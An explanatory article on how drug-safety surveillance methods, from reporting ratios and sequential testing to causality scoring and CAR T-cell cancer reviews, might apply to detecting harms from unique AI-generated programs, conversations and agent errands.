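# Detecting harm after deployment when every AI-generated artifact is unique

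## What does it mean for every AI artifact to be unique, and why does that matter for safety?

Pharmacovigilance, the work of finding harms from medicines after they go on sale, developed around products like a blood-pressure tablet that a million patients take in the same form. With generative AI, software that produces text, code or actions on request, one model can write a million people their own programs to remind them when to take that tablet, each with different code. If the tablet damages the kidneys of one patient in 10,000, about a hundred people suffer the same injury from the same product, and somebody may notice. If one reminder program in 10,000 rings twice and its owner takes a double dose, about a hundred people are also harmed, but by a hundred different programs that may have failed for different reasons.

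Medicine's reporting systems date from the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed this sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and around 10,000 babies had severe malformations, most visibly of the limbs, before manufacturers began to withdraw it in late 1961. Governments then set up permanent systems for doctors to report suspected harms, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began collecting reports from multiple countries in 1968.

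### Programs, conversations and errands

An *artifact* is one output that a user receives and relies on, such as a generated program, a conversation or an AI agent's sequence of actions. The *generator* is the fixed combination of model version, instructions and tools that produced it. An artifact is unique when no other user has the same one, even if other artifacts from the same generator share much of its code.

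In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) describes moving from a shared program to private ones. The scholar had logged swims for years in an app called Commit Swimming. When its developers began to phase out the version for individuals, Scheinfeldt asked Anthropic's model Claude for a replacement and got Swim Log, which also tracks gym sessions and estimates calories burned. A recipe app followed in October 2026 and a notes app in November. "I didn't have to look at any code at all," writes Scheinfeldt, who can make later changes by asking Claude. This is usually called vibe coding, which *Software as Content* (2026) defines as describing a program in ordinary language, accepting the code without detailed review and pasting any errors back into the prompt.

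The habit has spread well beyond programmers. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that people had created more than 50 million projects on Lovable, a service that builds applications from text requests, and were starting about a million more each week. According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of the people building there describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, including in healthcare and finance. The projects draw about 720 million visits a month in total, an average of about 14 each. The typical project must get far fewer, since a few popular sites surely take most of the traffic. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found moderately more new apps across four major app marketplaces but no rise in total usage. When more products share the same amount of use, people gain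 less experience of each one. Private programs like Swim Log don't have to appear in a marketplace.

Conversations reach far more people. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion in December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people also use it for a broader range of tasks over time. Two people who ask ChatGPT what to do about a missed tablet will usually get different wording, and their conversations diverge further as they ask follow-up questions.

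Personal agents are newer, and they take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that on December 2, 2026 the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can fill out forms and negotiate for its owner, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. OpenAI offers Dots only on paid plans, so the number of paying ChatGPT users, more than 100 million according to DoNews,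 is a rough ceiling on how many people could be using Dots so far. Each errand involves pages, forms and messages particular to one person on one day.

The model behind a brand can change from task to task. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power, and that it released two new models in the middle of that month. A complaint that names only "Dots" therefore does not identify which model produced the action.

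### What medicine holds constant

Medicine has long dealt with patients who differ from one another, but they mostly take uniform products. Manufacturers must make every batch of a tablet to the same specification, so when patients of different ages and with different illnesses develop the same rash after taking it, the tablet is an obvious possible cause. Treatments made for a single patient are the exception, and regulators did not design most of their methods for them.

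With AI, the user, the use and the product all vary, and they vary together because the user's request shapes the product. Someone who takes eight medicines will ask for a more complicated reminder program than someone who takes one, and is also more likely to fall, for reasons unrelated to software. If owners of complicated programs fall more often, the cause could be the code, their illnesses, or both. The user's influence may also go beyond the request. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports controlled experiments on how direct indicators of a user's gender and age affect the software that a model generates.

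### Recalls and patches need a shared version

A recall, a patch or a specific warning requires that many people have the same product and can identify it by name and version. If a batch of tablets contains an impurity, the manufacturer publishes the product name and batch number so that pharmacists can clear their shelves and patients can check the box at home. Software companies announce that version 4.2 has a fault and send everyone version 4.3. The public system for numbering security flaws also ties each flaw to named products and versions.

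A million reminder programs written by an AI model share no name or batch number. The model's developer can correct the model, which improves the programs it writes from then on but doesn't fix the faulty ones already on people's phones. A warning about "reminder programs written in March" would alarm many owners whose programs work, and people who have never looked at the code would struggle to tell whether theirs is faulty. Conversations and errands may leave nothing to repair, because the user has already followed the advice or the agent has already sent the email.

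Shared software may also split into private versions. In *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how app makers today send everybody the same build and leave a long tail of requests unfulfilled. For instance, a user of the notes app ColorNote complained of deleting notes by mistake and wanted a confirmation window. Wang and colleagues envisage the vendor's AI writing that feature, compiling a separate build and delivering it only to that user.

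Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026), in *User-Guided Evolution*, built something close to this at Siemens, using the open-source email program Mailspring. A user describes a change in plain language, and a coding agent edits the program's source code within limits the software's owner has set. The team submitted 28 requests: 15 from Mailspring's community forum, eight that its maintainers had refused, and five deliberately improper ones, such as a tool for mass-sending fake Microsoft login pages. The system declined all five improper requests and deployed 12 changes, a median of seven minutes after the request. One, which let users reply from a different account, rewrote a single condition in the code.

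Every trial began from a clean copy of Mailspring, but real users would add changes on top of earlier ones. Seven of the 12 changes altered the same configuration file, so combined changes are likely to conflict. Dong and colleagues expect that each official release would have to coexist with hundreds of slightly different variants. This would include releases that fix safety problems. Their design has an advantage over free-standing programs like Swim Log because it records where each change came from and which checks it passed. An owner with access to those records could look for variants that contain a known fault. The system can also restore an earlier build, but this may not undo effects outside the program or lasting changes to data.

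### Why testing before release leaves gaps

Drug trials test the same tablet that patients will later take, so their results are about the actual product. They can still miss a rare harm. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases.

People who test an AI model before release examine samples of what it might produce. Suppose they have it write 3,000 reminder programs and find no dangerous fault in any. A standard approximation, the rule of three, holds that when *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. At that rate, one in 1,000 here, a million programs could include as many as 1,000 dangerous ones, and the test would not identify them. Even this bound assumes that real users make the same kinds of requests as the testers.

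That assumption is hard to defend. Safety standards call for manufacturers to state a product's intended use and anticipate foreseeable misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

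The alternative is to test each artifact before its user gets it. This helps, but it can miss faults, as it did in the Mailspring trial. All 12 changes passed the program's full test suite and further tests that the agent had written, but two were still partly broken in use. One was meant to play a custom sound when mail arrived. The agent's tests simulated the playback, but in the running program a security policy blocked the sound file, so the user heard nothing. Dong and colleagues say such failures occur because an agent's tests share the assumptions of its code.

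A separate tester avoids some of this. Wang and colleagues built one, called Aladdin, which works through an app's screens to find the feature a user requested and check that it behaves correctly. On app versions with correct features, it reached 81.2% accuracy. On a mixture of correct and faulty versions, its specificity averaged 89.1%, so it let through about one faulty version in nine.

*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) observes that researchers usually evaluate generated software shortly after its creation and under bounded conditions. Code that works at first may still manage memory and other resources badly over a long run. There is also little opportunity to separately test a conversation or a task an AI carries out for a user, because the user may be relying on it while it is still under way.

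### The vocabulary of drug safety, applied to one fall

Ruth, an imaginary 71-year-old, asks an AI model for a program that rings at eight each morning until she confirms that she has taken her blood-pressure tablet. The program keeps its list of confirmed doses only in temporary memory. It works for 30 days. Then her phone installs an update and restarts at noon, which erases the list, and the program rings again. Ruth takes a second tablet, feels faint and falls.

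Her fall is an *adverse event*, something harmful that happens after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. The fall counts even if an ear infection made her dizzy, because nobody has to establish the cause at this stage.

Ruth, her doctor or the AI company could then report the fall to a body that collects such cases. This would be a *spontaneous report*, meaning a report of a suspected harm made outside any planned study. Her doctor might well report the tablet and leave out the program, since the tablet has a name and medicine has an established form for reporting it.

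*Exposure* is the amount of use over which harms could have occurred, and it is the denominator of a harm rate. For the tablet it might be a million patients over a month. For Ruth's program it is 30 days, or arguably one restart, since this fault can appear only after a restart. Real programs can have been used nearly as little. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes an exam-marking program that a teacher developed with AI. By July 2026 the teacher was its only user and had marked one real exam with it, covering 27 students and 324 answers.

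A *signal* is evidence of a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof of cause. Several reports of falls among patients on the same tablet might be a signal. Ruth's report concerns a program that nobody else has, so other users' reports can add to hers only if an investigator first groups her program with others, such as those from the same generator.

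*Active surveillance* means searching records of use for harm without waiting for someone to report it. The exam-marking program would allow this because it keeps a permanent log of every AI suggestion and every human decision, which an investigator could search for marks that the teacher had to correct. Ruth's program keeps no log, but the AI company may still have the conversation in which she asked for the program, and perhaps a later one in which she complains that it rang twice.

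## How do drug-safety methods find a harm among many separate reports?

Daniel, another imaginary patient, takes the same blood-pressure tablet as Ruth and gets a rash six days after starting it. Rashes are common and most have nothing to do with a new medicine, so Daniel's doctor can't tell whether the tablet caused his. A regulator that receives reports from thousands of doctors has a better chance of finding out, because it can check whether rashes make up a larger share of the reports on this tablet than of the reports on other products.

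### From the doctor's form to a regulator's decision

The doctor fills in a form with the patient's age and sex, the suspected product, what happened and when. In the United States, the form goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), directly or through the manufacturer, and is added to the agency's Adverse Event Reporting System. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20.7 million reports from this database, covering 2004 to mid-2026.

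Reports can be counted together only if they describe the same harm in the same words. Coders therefore translate phrases like "blotchy arms" and "itchy red patches" into standard terms from the medical dictionary MedDRA. This coding can lose important distinctions. Qi and colleagues wanted to study osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply, at sites other than the jaw, but many reports carry only the general term "osteonecrosis". By looking mainly for mouth and tooth problems elsewhere in the same report, the team reclassified 9,804 of 33,964 apparent non-jaw cases as probable jaw cases.

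Software screens the database of reports for products and events that are reported together more often than expected, and clinical reviewers read those reports. The FDA may follow up a possible problem with studies in other large databases, according to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*. It can then change the product's label, restrict its use, warn the public or, rarely, take it off the market.

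An unusually high count is only the start of this process. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statistical association in a database from a signal, and recommends reading the reports case by case as the first step from association to signal.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the database holds 100,000 reports. Of these, 400 are about the tablet, 912 mention a rash, and 12 do both. A two-by-two table sorts every report by product and by event:

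| | Rash | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other products | 900 | 98,700 | 99,600 |
| Total | 912 | 99,088 | 100,000 |

Rash appears in 3% of the tablet's reports (12 of 400) and in 0.9% of the reports on everything else (900 of 99,600). Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio*, which is 3.3 here. The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds, which are 12 to 388 for the tablet and 900 to 98,700 for other products. This ratio is 3.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 6.0. The two measures stay close as long as the event makes up a small share of reports.

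Both measure *disproportionality*, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all other products' reports. Fusaroli and colleagues trace the approach to 1992, when Bruno Stricker used reports to study whether the antibiotic cefaclor was linked to serum sickness, an immune reaction. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* applies a common rule that flags a pair if it has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what chance would tend to produce. The tablet's value is about 19, so it passes easily.

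The *information component* starts from an expected count. If rashes were equally common in reports on every product, the tablet's 400 reports would include 400 × 912 / 100,000, or 3.65 of them. The database has 12. With *O* for the observed count and *E* for the expected one, R Documentation's *Information component* gives the formula:

IC = log₂((*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5))

For the tablet, the information component is log₂(12.5 / 4.15), or 1.59. Zero means the reports match expectation, and each additional unit doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports, so 1.59 means roughly three times as many reports as expected. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden uses the information component to search the World Health Organization's international collection of reports, which it manages.

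### Why small counts need shrinkage

Adding one half to both counts in the formula matters most when there are few reports. For example, a rarely used medicine might have a single report of a rare event and an expected count of 0.01. The observed count is 100 times the expected one, yet a single coincidence could explain it. Adding the halves reduces the ratio to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9, which gives an information component of 1.56. That is slightly below the tablet's value, which is based on 12 reports.

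Statisticians call this pull towards zero *shrinkage*. Norén and colleagues explain that ratios of observed to expected counts are sensitive to random fluctuation when the expected count is low, and that shrinkage protects against spurious associations. Its effect fades as evidence accumulates. With 1,200 reports against an expected 365, adding the halves changes the information component by about 0.001.

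Shrinkage alone doesn't separate the tablet from the single report, since their values are almost equal. Analysts therefore also calculate a 95% credibility interval, a range that probably contains the true value, and look at its lower end. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* uses the approximation that Norén and colleagues published:

Lower bound = IC − 3.3 / (*O* + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (*O* + 0.5)^1.5

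For the tablet, this gives a bound of 1.59 − 0.93 − 0.05, or about 0.61, which is above zero, so the pair counts as disproportionate. For the single report, the bound is about −2.2, so nobody would pursue it on the numbers alone. The exact method in R Documentation takes the interval from a gamma distribution and puts the tablet's bound at 0.66, so the approximation is slightly conservative here.

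The drawback of this protection is that, under the same formula, two reports can never raise the bound above zero, however small the expected count, and three can do so only if the expected count is below about a third. The tablet's bound is above zero because all 12 patients took the same product. If each had used a different AI-written program, the table would need 12 rows with one rash in each.

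Screening many products at once also produces false alarms. Qi and colleagues tested 432 active ingredients. Even if none had any effect, a test with a 2.5% error rate would flag about 11. They therefore flagged a drug only if it met the criteria of four different measures, and accepted that they might miss some real harms.

### What reports leave out and what distorts them

Most harms never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers detected harms by other means and then checked how many had been reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives their median estimate as 94% of harms unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. At those rates, 12 reports could represent between 67 and 600 rashes. Even severe harms can go mostly unreported. *Adverse drug reaction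 management in hospital settings* states that Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and that only 4% reached the national reporting programme.

If doctors under-reported every product and every event equally, the ratios in the table would stay about the same, though smaller counts would make them less certain. In practice, doctors are more likely to report a surprising reaction to a new drug than a familiar reaction to an old one.

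The table also omits exposure, the number of people who used the drug. Twelve rashes among 10,000 users would be a much greater risk than 12 among ten million, but the table would look the same. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (Segar, Lambeth and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. These catheters treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses. Cardiac tamponade, in which fluid around the heart stops it from filling properly, featured in 15.6% of reports on one model, Farapulse. In a registry of 17,642 Farapulse procedures, it occurred in 0.36%. Mistaking the share of reports for the risk to a patient would overstate that risk by a factor of about 43.

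Fusaroli and colleagues cite an estimate that over 66% of published disproportionality studies over-interpret their results, for instance by claiming that a drug caused a harm without addressing possible biases, or by calculating a risk from reports alone.

Duplicate reports inflate counts. Daniel's doctor might report the rash to the FDA while Daniel tells the manufacturer, which sends in its own report. Qi and colleagues began with 24.8 million rows and removed 4.1 million, about one in six, that repeated a case already in the data. Among the remaining records of how long drugs took to cause osteonecrosis, 1,215 of 12,392 still matched another record on drug, dates, sex and country. The researchers treated these as probable duplicates entered under separate case numbers. If the tablet's 12 reports described six patients, each counted twice, removing the duplicates would lower its bound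 from 0.61 to about −0.74.

Publicity and lawsuits can bring in reports that nobody would otherwise have sent. For tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that is the subject of mass litigation in the United States, Qi and colleagues found a reporting odds ratio of 157.9 for osteonecrosis outside the jaw, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. The ratio was 6.33 among reports from health professionals and 6.24 in Canada's database, which still shows an association but is about one twenty-fifth as large.

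A large number of reports about one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect known as *masking*. Suppose a lawsuit over a different medicine adds 3,000 rash reports to the example. The tablet still has 12 rash reports, but its expected count rises from 3.65 to 15.2, so it now appears to have fewer than expected.

Qi and colleagues tested for masking with 34 common drugs that have no plausible link to osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins. Without distortion, their odds ratios should have clustered around 1. All 34 were below 1, and the median was 0.16. Removing reports on the drugs that dominated the osteonecrosis data raised the other drugs' estimates by a factor of about 2.35. An increase of that size would still leave the median well below 1, so masking probably explains only part of the gap. Masking may also be less of a problem elsewhere. *Age-stratified safety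 signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Osteonecrosis outside the jaw is one of those rarely reported events.

### Records that include people who came to no harm

Insurance claims and health records can supply the missing denominator, because they also cover patients who took a medicine and had no trouble with it. The FDA uses its Sentinel System for this kind of active surveillance, running studies across records held by insurers and other organisations.

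After approving the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa) in October 2010, FDA received many reports of bleeding, which can be fatal and is a known risk of all blood thinners. The agency wanted to know whether patients bled more on dabigatran than on warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for decades. In Mini-Sentinel, the system's pilot, new users of warfarin had 1.8 to 2.6 times as many bleeds in the gut and brain per day at risk as new users of dabigatran (FDA, 2012). *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (CardioExchange, 2013) reports that three agency officials attributed the many dabigatran reports to "stimulated reporting", because doctors were watching the new drug closely and had stopped remarking on warfarin's bleeds.

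That reassurance was partly wrong. The pilot included only about 10,600 new users of dabigatran and did not adjust for differences in age or illness between the two groups, which can make a comparison of rates misleading even when the denominators are known. FDA (2014) then studied more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or older and adjusted for many such differences. Patients on dabigatran had 28% more major bleeding in the gut than those on warfarin, but 66% less bleeding in the brain and a lower death rate. The reports had pointed to a real problem in the gut, but they could not show its size or the drug's benefits.

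In July 2023, FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among users of GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. Individual trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs raised the risk, so the agency combined 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increase (FDA, 2026). It also used Sentinel to compare 1.16 million people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes medicine.

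Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports adjusted rates of 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk in the two groups over time, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.08. An increase of more than about 8% would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data. Claims record self-harm that led to medical care, so they provide little evidence about suicidal thoughts, but the trials had also covered those. In January 2026 FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from Wegovy and two similar weight-loss products. The warning was originally based on experience with older weight-loss drugs.

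Investigators usually find a possible harm through reports and then use epidemiological data to check it, as they did with Sentinel. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data, and most of those analyses followed up a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere. When FDA used Sentinel to look for unsuspected harms of three medicines, none of the statistical alerts led to a new signal. In a pilot with British primary care records, investigators reviewed about 500 statistical signals and dismissed more than 400 at the first check.

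### Checking again every week

A new vaccine can reach millions of people within months, so investigators want to check the records every week, while the vaccination program can still be changed. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Weekly tests of accumulating data share earlier records, so their combined chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

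The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, sets a stricter threshold for the whole series of checks. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes, investigators calculate a critical value before monitoring begins, based on the number of checks they plan and the amount of data they expect at each. At every check, they find the level of risk that best fits the data so far and calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better that level fits than no added risk. They declare a signal as soon as the logarithm of the ratio exceeds the critical value.

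Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with a Poisson distribution. Under that model, the logarithm equals *O* × ln(*O* / *E*) − (*O* − *E*) when the observed count *O* is higher than the expected count *E*, and zero otherwise.

Suppose past rates predict 4 seizures among vaccinated children by week eight, and the records show 10. The result is 3.16. If the critical value is 3.5, the investigators keep watching, even though the chance of seeing 10 or more at past rates would be under 1% in a single test. By week nine, the records show 12 seizures against an expected 4.5. The result is now 4.27, which is above the critical value, so the investigators declare a signal.

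The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organisations, pioneered this kind of monitoring. One of its first successes was detecting an increased risk of seizures in children aged 12 to 47 months after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*). As a result, doctors switched to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

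An early alarm can also fade as more data come in. Gandhi and colleagues recount that monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix first suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last. The first people to get a vaccine may already be at higher risk. The test also assumes that data from earlier checks stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, but hospitals and insurers keep adding to them. Some Datalink studies have waited 12 weeks for the records to become more complete, which loses some of the speed of weekly checks.

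All 18 monitoring studies in Gandhi and colleagues' review were about vaccines. A vaccine is a brief exposure, and many of its possible harms appear within a known number of days. Someone who takes a tablet for years may develop kidney damage at any time, so it is harder to decide which weeks to count.

### Judging a single case

Daniel's doctor can't determine from counts whether the tablet caused this particular rash. Medicine uses *causality assessment* for that purpose, which is a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product caused the harm in one case.

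The doctor first checks the timing. A rash that began before the first tablet can't be a reaction to it, but one that starts six days later could be. The doctor then looks for other possible causes. Daniel began an antibiotic for a chest infection in the same week, which could also explain the rash.

Doctors can learn more by stopping the suspected product, a step called *dechallenge*. Daniel stops the tablet but keeps taking the antibiotic, and the rash fades in four days. This counts against the antibiotic as the cause. Dechallenge works only if the treatment can be withdrawn, which rules out one-time treatments such as CAR T-cell therapy, an infusion of a patient's own modified immune cells.

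*Rechallenge* means giving the product again to see whether the harm returns. Doctors rarely do this on purpose after a serious reaction, but it sometimes happens by accident, as when Daniel finds the old packet two months later, takes a tablet and has the same rash by evening.

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre sort such evidence into six categories, known as the WHO-UMC system:

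| Category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other illness or drug explains the event; it responds plausibly to withdrawal; it is a specific, recognisable medical event; rechallenge is positive, where needed |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; another cause is unlikely; the event responds reasonably to withdrawal; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing |
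| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and another explanation is plausible |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data, or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

At his first visit, Daniel's case is "possible" because of the antibiotic. It becomes "probable" once the rash has faded, and could reach "certain" after the accidental rechallenge if the assessor considers the rash distinctive enough.

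These categories leave much to the assessor's judgement. In 1981 Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published a scoring system to make these judgements more consistent. It has ten questions, and an unknown answer always scores zero. The last column shows the scores for Daniel's case after the rechallenge.

| Question | Yes | No | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
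| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
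| Did it worsen with a higher dose or ease with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Daniel scores 2 at the first visit. He gets two points for timing and one for the doctor's examination of the rash, and loses one because the antibiotic could also explain it. The successful dechallenge adds a point and rules out the antibiotic, which changes the score for other causes from −1 to +2 and brings the total to 6. Rechallenge raises it to 8.

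A score of 8 is one point short of "definite". The missing point is given for earlier conclusive reports, so the first cases of a new reaction can't receive it, however clear they are. The thresholds are conventions, and a score of 8 does not correspond to any particular probability that the tablet caused the reaction.

Ruth's fall would be harder to score than Daniel's rash. It was over in seconds, so stopping the tablet afterwards would not show whether the tablet had caused it. If a blood test that day had shown a high level of the drug, her doctor could have blamed the tablet with some confidence, but none of the ten questions covers why she took two tablets.

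## How does medicine monitor treatments made for a single patient?

Daniel's doctor could learn from other patients' rashes because they had all taken the same tablet. CAR T-cell therapy, a treatment for some blood cancers, doesn't allow this comparison because each dose is made from one patient's own modified cells and given only to that patient. Regulators still concluded that it carries a small risk of causing a second cancer. They could do so because they knew almost exactly how many people had received it, could group products made in the same way, and could check a tumour for a piece of the treatment.

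### One patient's cells, one dose

T cells are white blood cells that kill infected and abnormal cells. To make a dose of CAR-T therapy, a hospital collects T cells from the patient's blood and sends them to the manufacturer. The manufacturer mixes them with a virus that can't multiply but inserts an extra gene into their DNA. With this gene, the cells produce a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), which attaches to a protein on the cancer cells. The manufacturer grows the modified cells and ships them back. After a short course of chemotherapy, the patient usually receives them in a single infusion.

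The manufacturer uses the same virus and the same gene for every patient, but it can't choose where the gene lands in each cell's DNA. If it lands near a gene that controls growth, it could help turn the cell cancerous. Regulators knew of this risk when they approved the products, and they advised doctors to monitor patients for life. The manufacturing process corresponds most closely to an AI generator, and each infusion bag corresponds to an artifact.

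### Thirty-eight cancers among 42,500 patients

Doctors give CAR T-cell therapy to people with cancers of the B cells, another type of white blood cell. In November 2023, the FDA announced that it was investigating reports of T-cell cancers in people who had received it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then reviewed the evidence on all six CAR T-cell products it had recommended for approval. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes the review. The agency searched its database of suspected reactions for the relevant MedDRA terms and asked the manufacturers for every case they knew of, the number of patients treated and the usual rate of T-cell cancers in similar patients.

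By April 11, 2024, the agency had 38 cases among about 42,500 patients, or roughly one per 1,100. The companies could count treated patients with unusual accuracy because each patient gets one dose, made to order. For a tablet, investigators would have to estimate exposure from sales or insurance claims, which don't show how many people took all their tablets.

The number of cases was less certain, because of under-reporting and publicity. The EMA had 25 cases at the end of 2023 and 38 less than four months later. Several thousand more patients had received the therapy by then, but at about one case per 1,000, they would account for only some of the 13 extra reports. Berg and colleagues suggest that the FDA's announcement also made doctors more aware of the problem, much as attention to dabigatran led to more reports of bleeding.

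Other researchers found rates ranging from one case in 449 patients to three in 11,345, and one group found none among 355. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a single case in 449 patients is compatible with a true rate between about 0.06 and 12 per 1,000.

The EMA's reviewers judged each case using the WHO-UMC categories, but they had to change the criteria. In 19 of the 38 cases, a laboratory had tested the tumour for the inserted gene, and the reviewers relied mainly on the result:

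| Category | What the reviewers had | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | The tumour consisted mainly of cells carrying the inserted gene | 7 |
| Possible | No test, and no other cause that was clearly more likely | 13 |
| Unlikely | A test that found no inserted gene, or only a little | 12 |
| Unassessable | Inconclusive or contradictory information | 5 |
| Conditional | A test result still to come | 1 |

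Of the 12 "unlikely" cases, seven had tumours without the gene and five had tumours with a small amount of it. In those five, the reviewers thought CAR T cells had probably entered a tumour that began from other cells. The reviewers classified all 19 tested cases as "probable" or "unlikely" and left all 19 untested cases unresolved.

### What the reviewers had to do without

Because patients generally receive the treatment only once, the reviewers could not stop it to see whether the harm went away (dechallenge) or give it again to see whether the harm returned (rechallenge). Someone investigating an AI system can often run it again. The reviewers also could not look for more cancers at higher doses, because they did not expect the risk to depend on the dose.

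They also couldn't say how many times more likely a T-cell cancer is after the therapy than without it. Estimating this *relative risk* requires a comparison group of similar patients who did not have the therapy, and people with a B-cell cancer already have a higher risk of T-cell cancer. In one study cited by Berg and colleagues, T-cell lymphoma was almost five times as common in people with B-cell lymphoma as in the general population. In a second study, the excess was 18 cases per 100,000 person-years.

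A rough calculation shows why these figures did not settle the question. If the risk is five times the normal one, the excess is four-fifths of the total, so the total is 22.5 cases per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, if the 42,500 patients had been followed for an average of one year, about 10 would have developed a T-cell cancer anyway, and 38 cases would be four times the expected number. If the average were three years, the expected number would be 29 and the ratio only 1.3.

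The comparison would be doubtful even if the exact length of follow-up were known. The background risk varies with the type of B-cell cancer, and the EMA found very little data on two relevant types, multiple myeloma and acute lymphocytic leukaemia. People who receive CAR T-cell therapy have also usually had several earlier treatments, and chemotherapy can itself cause cancer. The agency therefore published no estimate of relative risk.

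### A piece of the product in the tumour

The inserted gene does not occur naturally, so a tumour made up of cells that carry it must have grown from a cell in the infusion. The seven positive tumours therefore gave doctors evidence they almost never have for a tablet.

This doesn't prove that the gene caused the cancer. For example, *At the Crossroads of Lineage*, a review by Lorentzen, Tsang and colleagues (2026), describes a patient with multiple myeloma who developed diarrhoea and lost weight four months after the therapy. Doctors found ulcers in the small intestine, and a biopsy showed a T-cell lymphoma. The lymphoma cells all had the inserted gene at the same place, within a gene called SSU72, but they also had other mutations. The patient's doctors concluded that the insertion may have contributed but was not the only cause.

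A patient at Stanford developed a T-cell lymphoma only 54 days after the infusion. The researchers found no sign that the inserted gene had caused it. In a sample taken before the infusion, 0.006% of the cells examined already belonged to an abnormal-looking family of T cells, from which the lymphoma may have grown. Without that sample, the timing would have suggested that the therapy was the cause.

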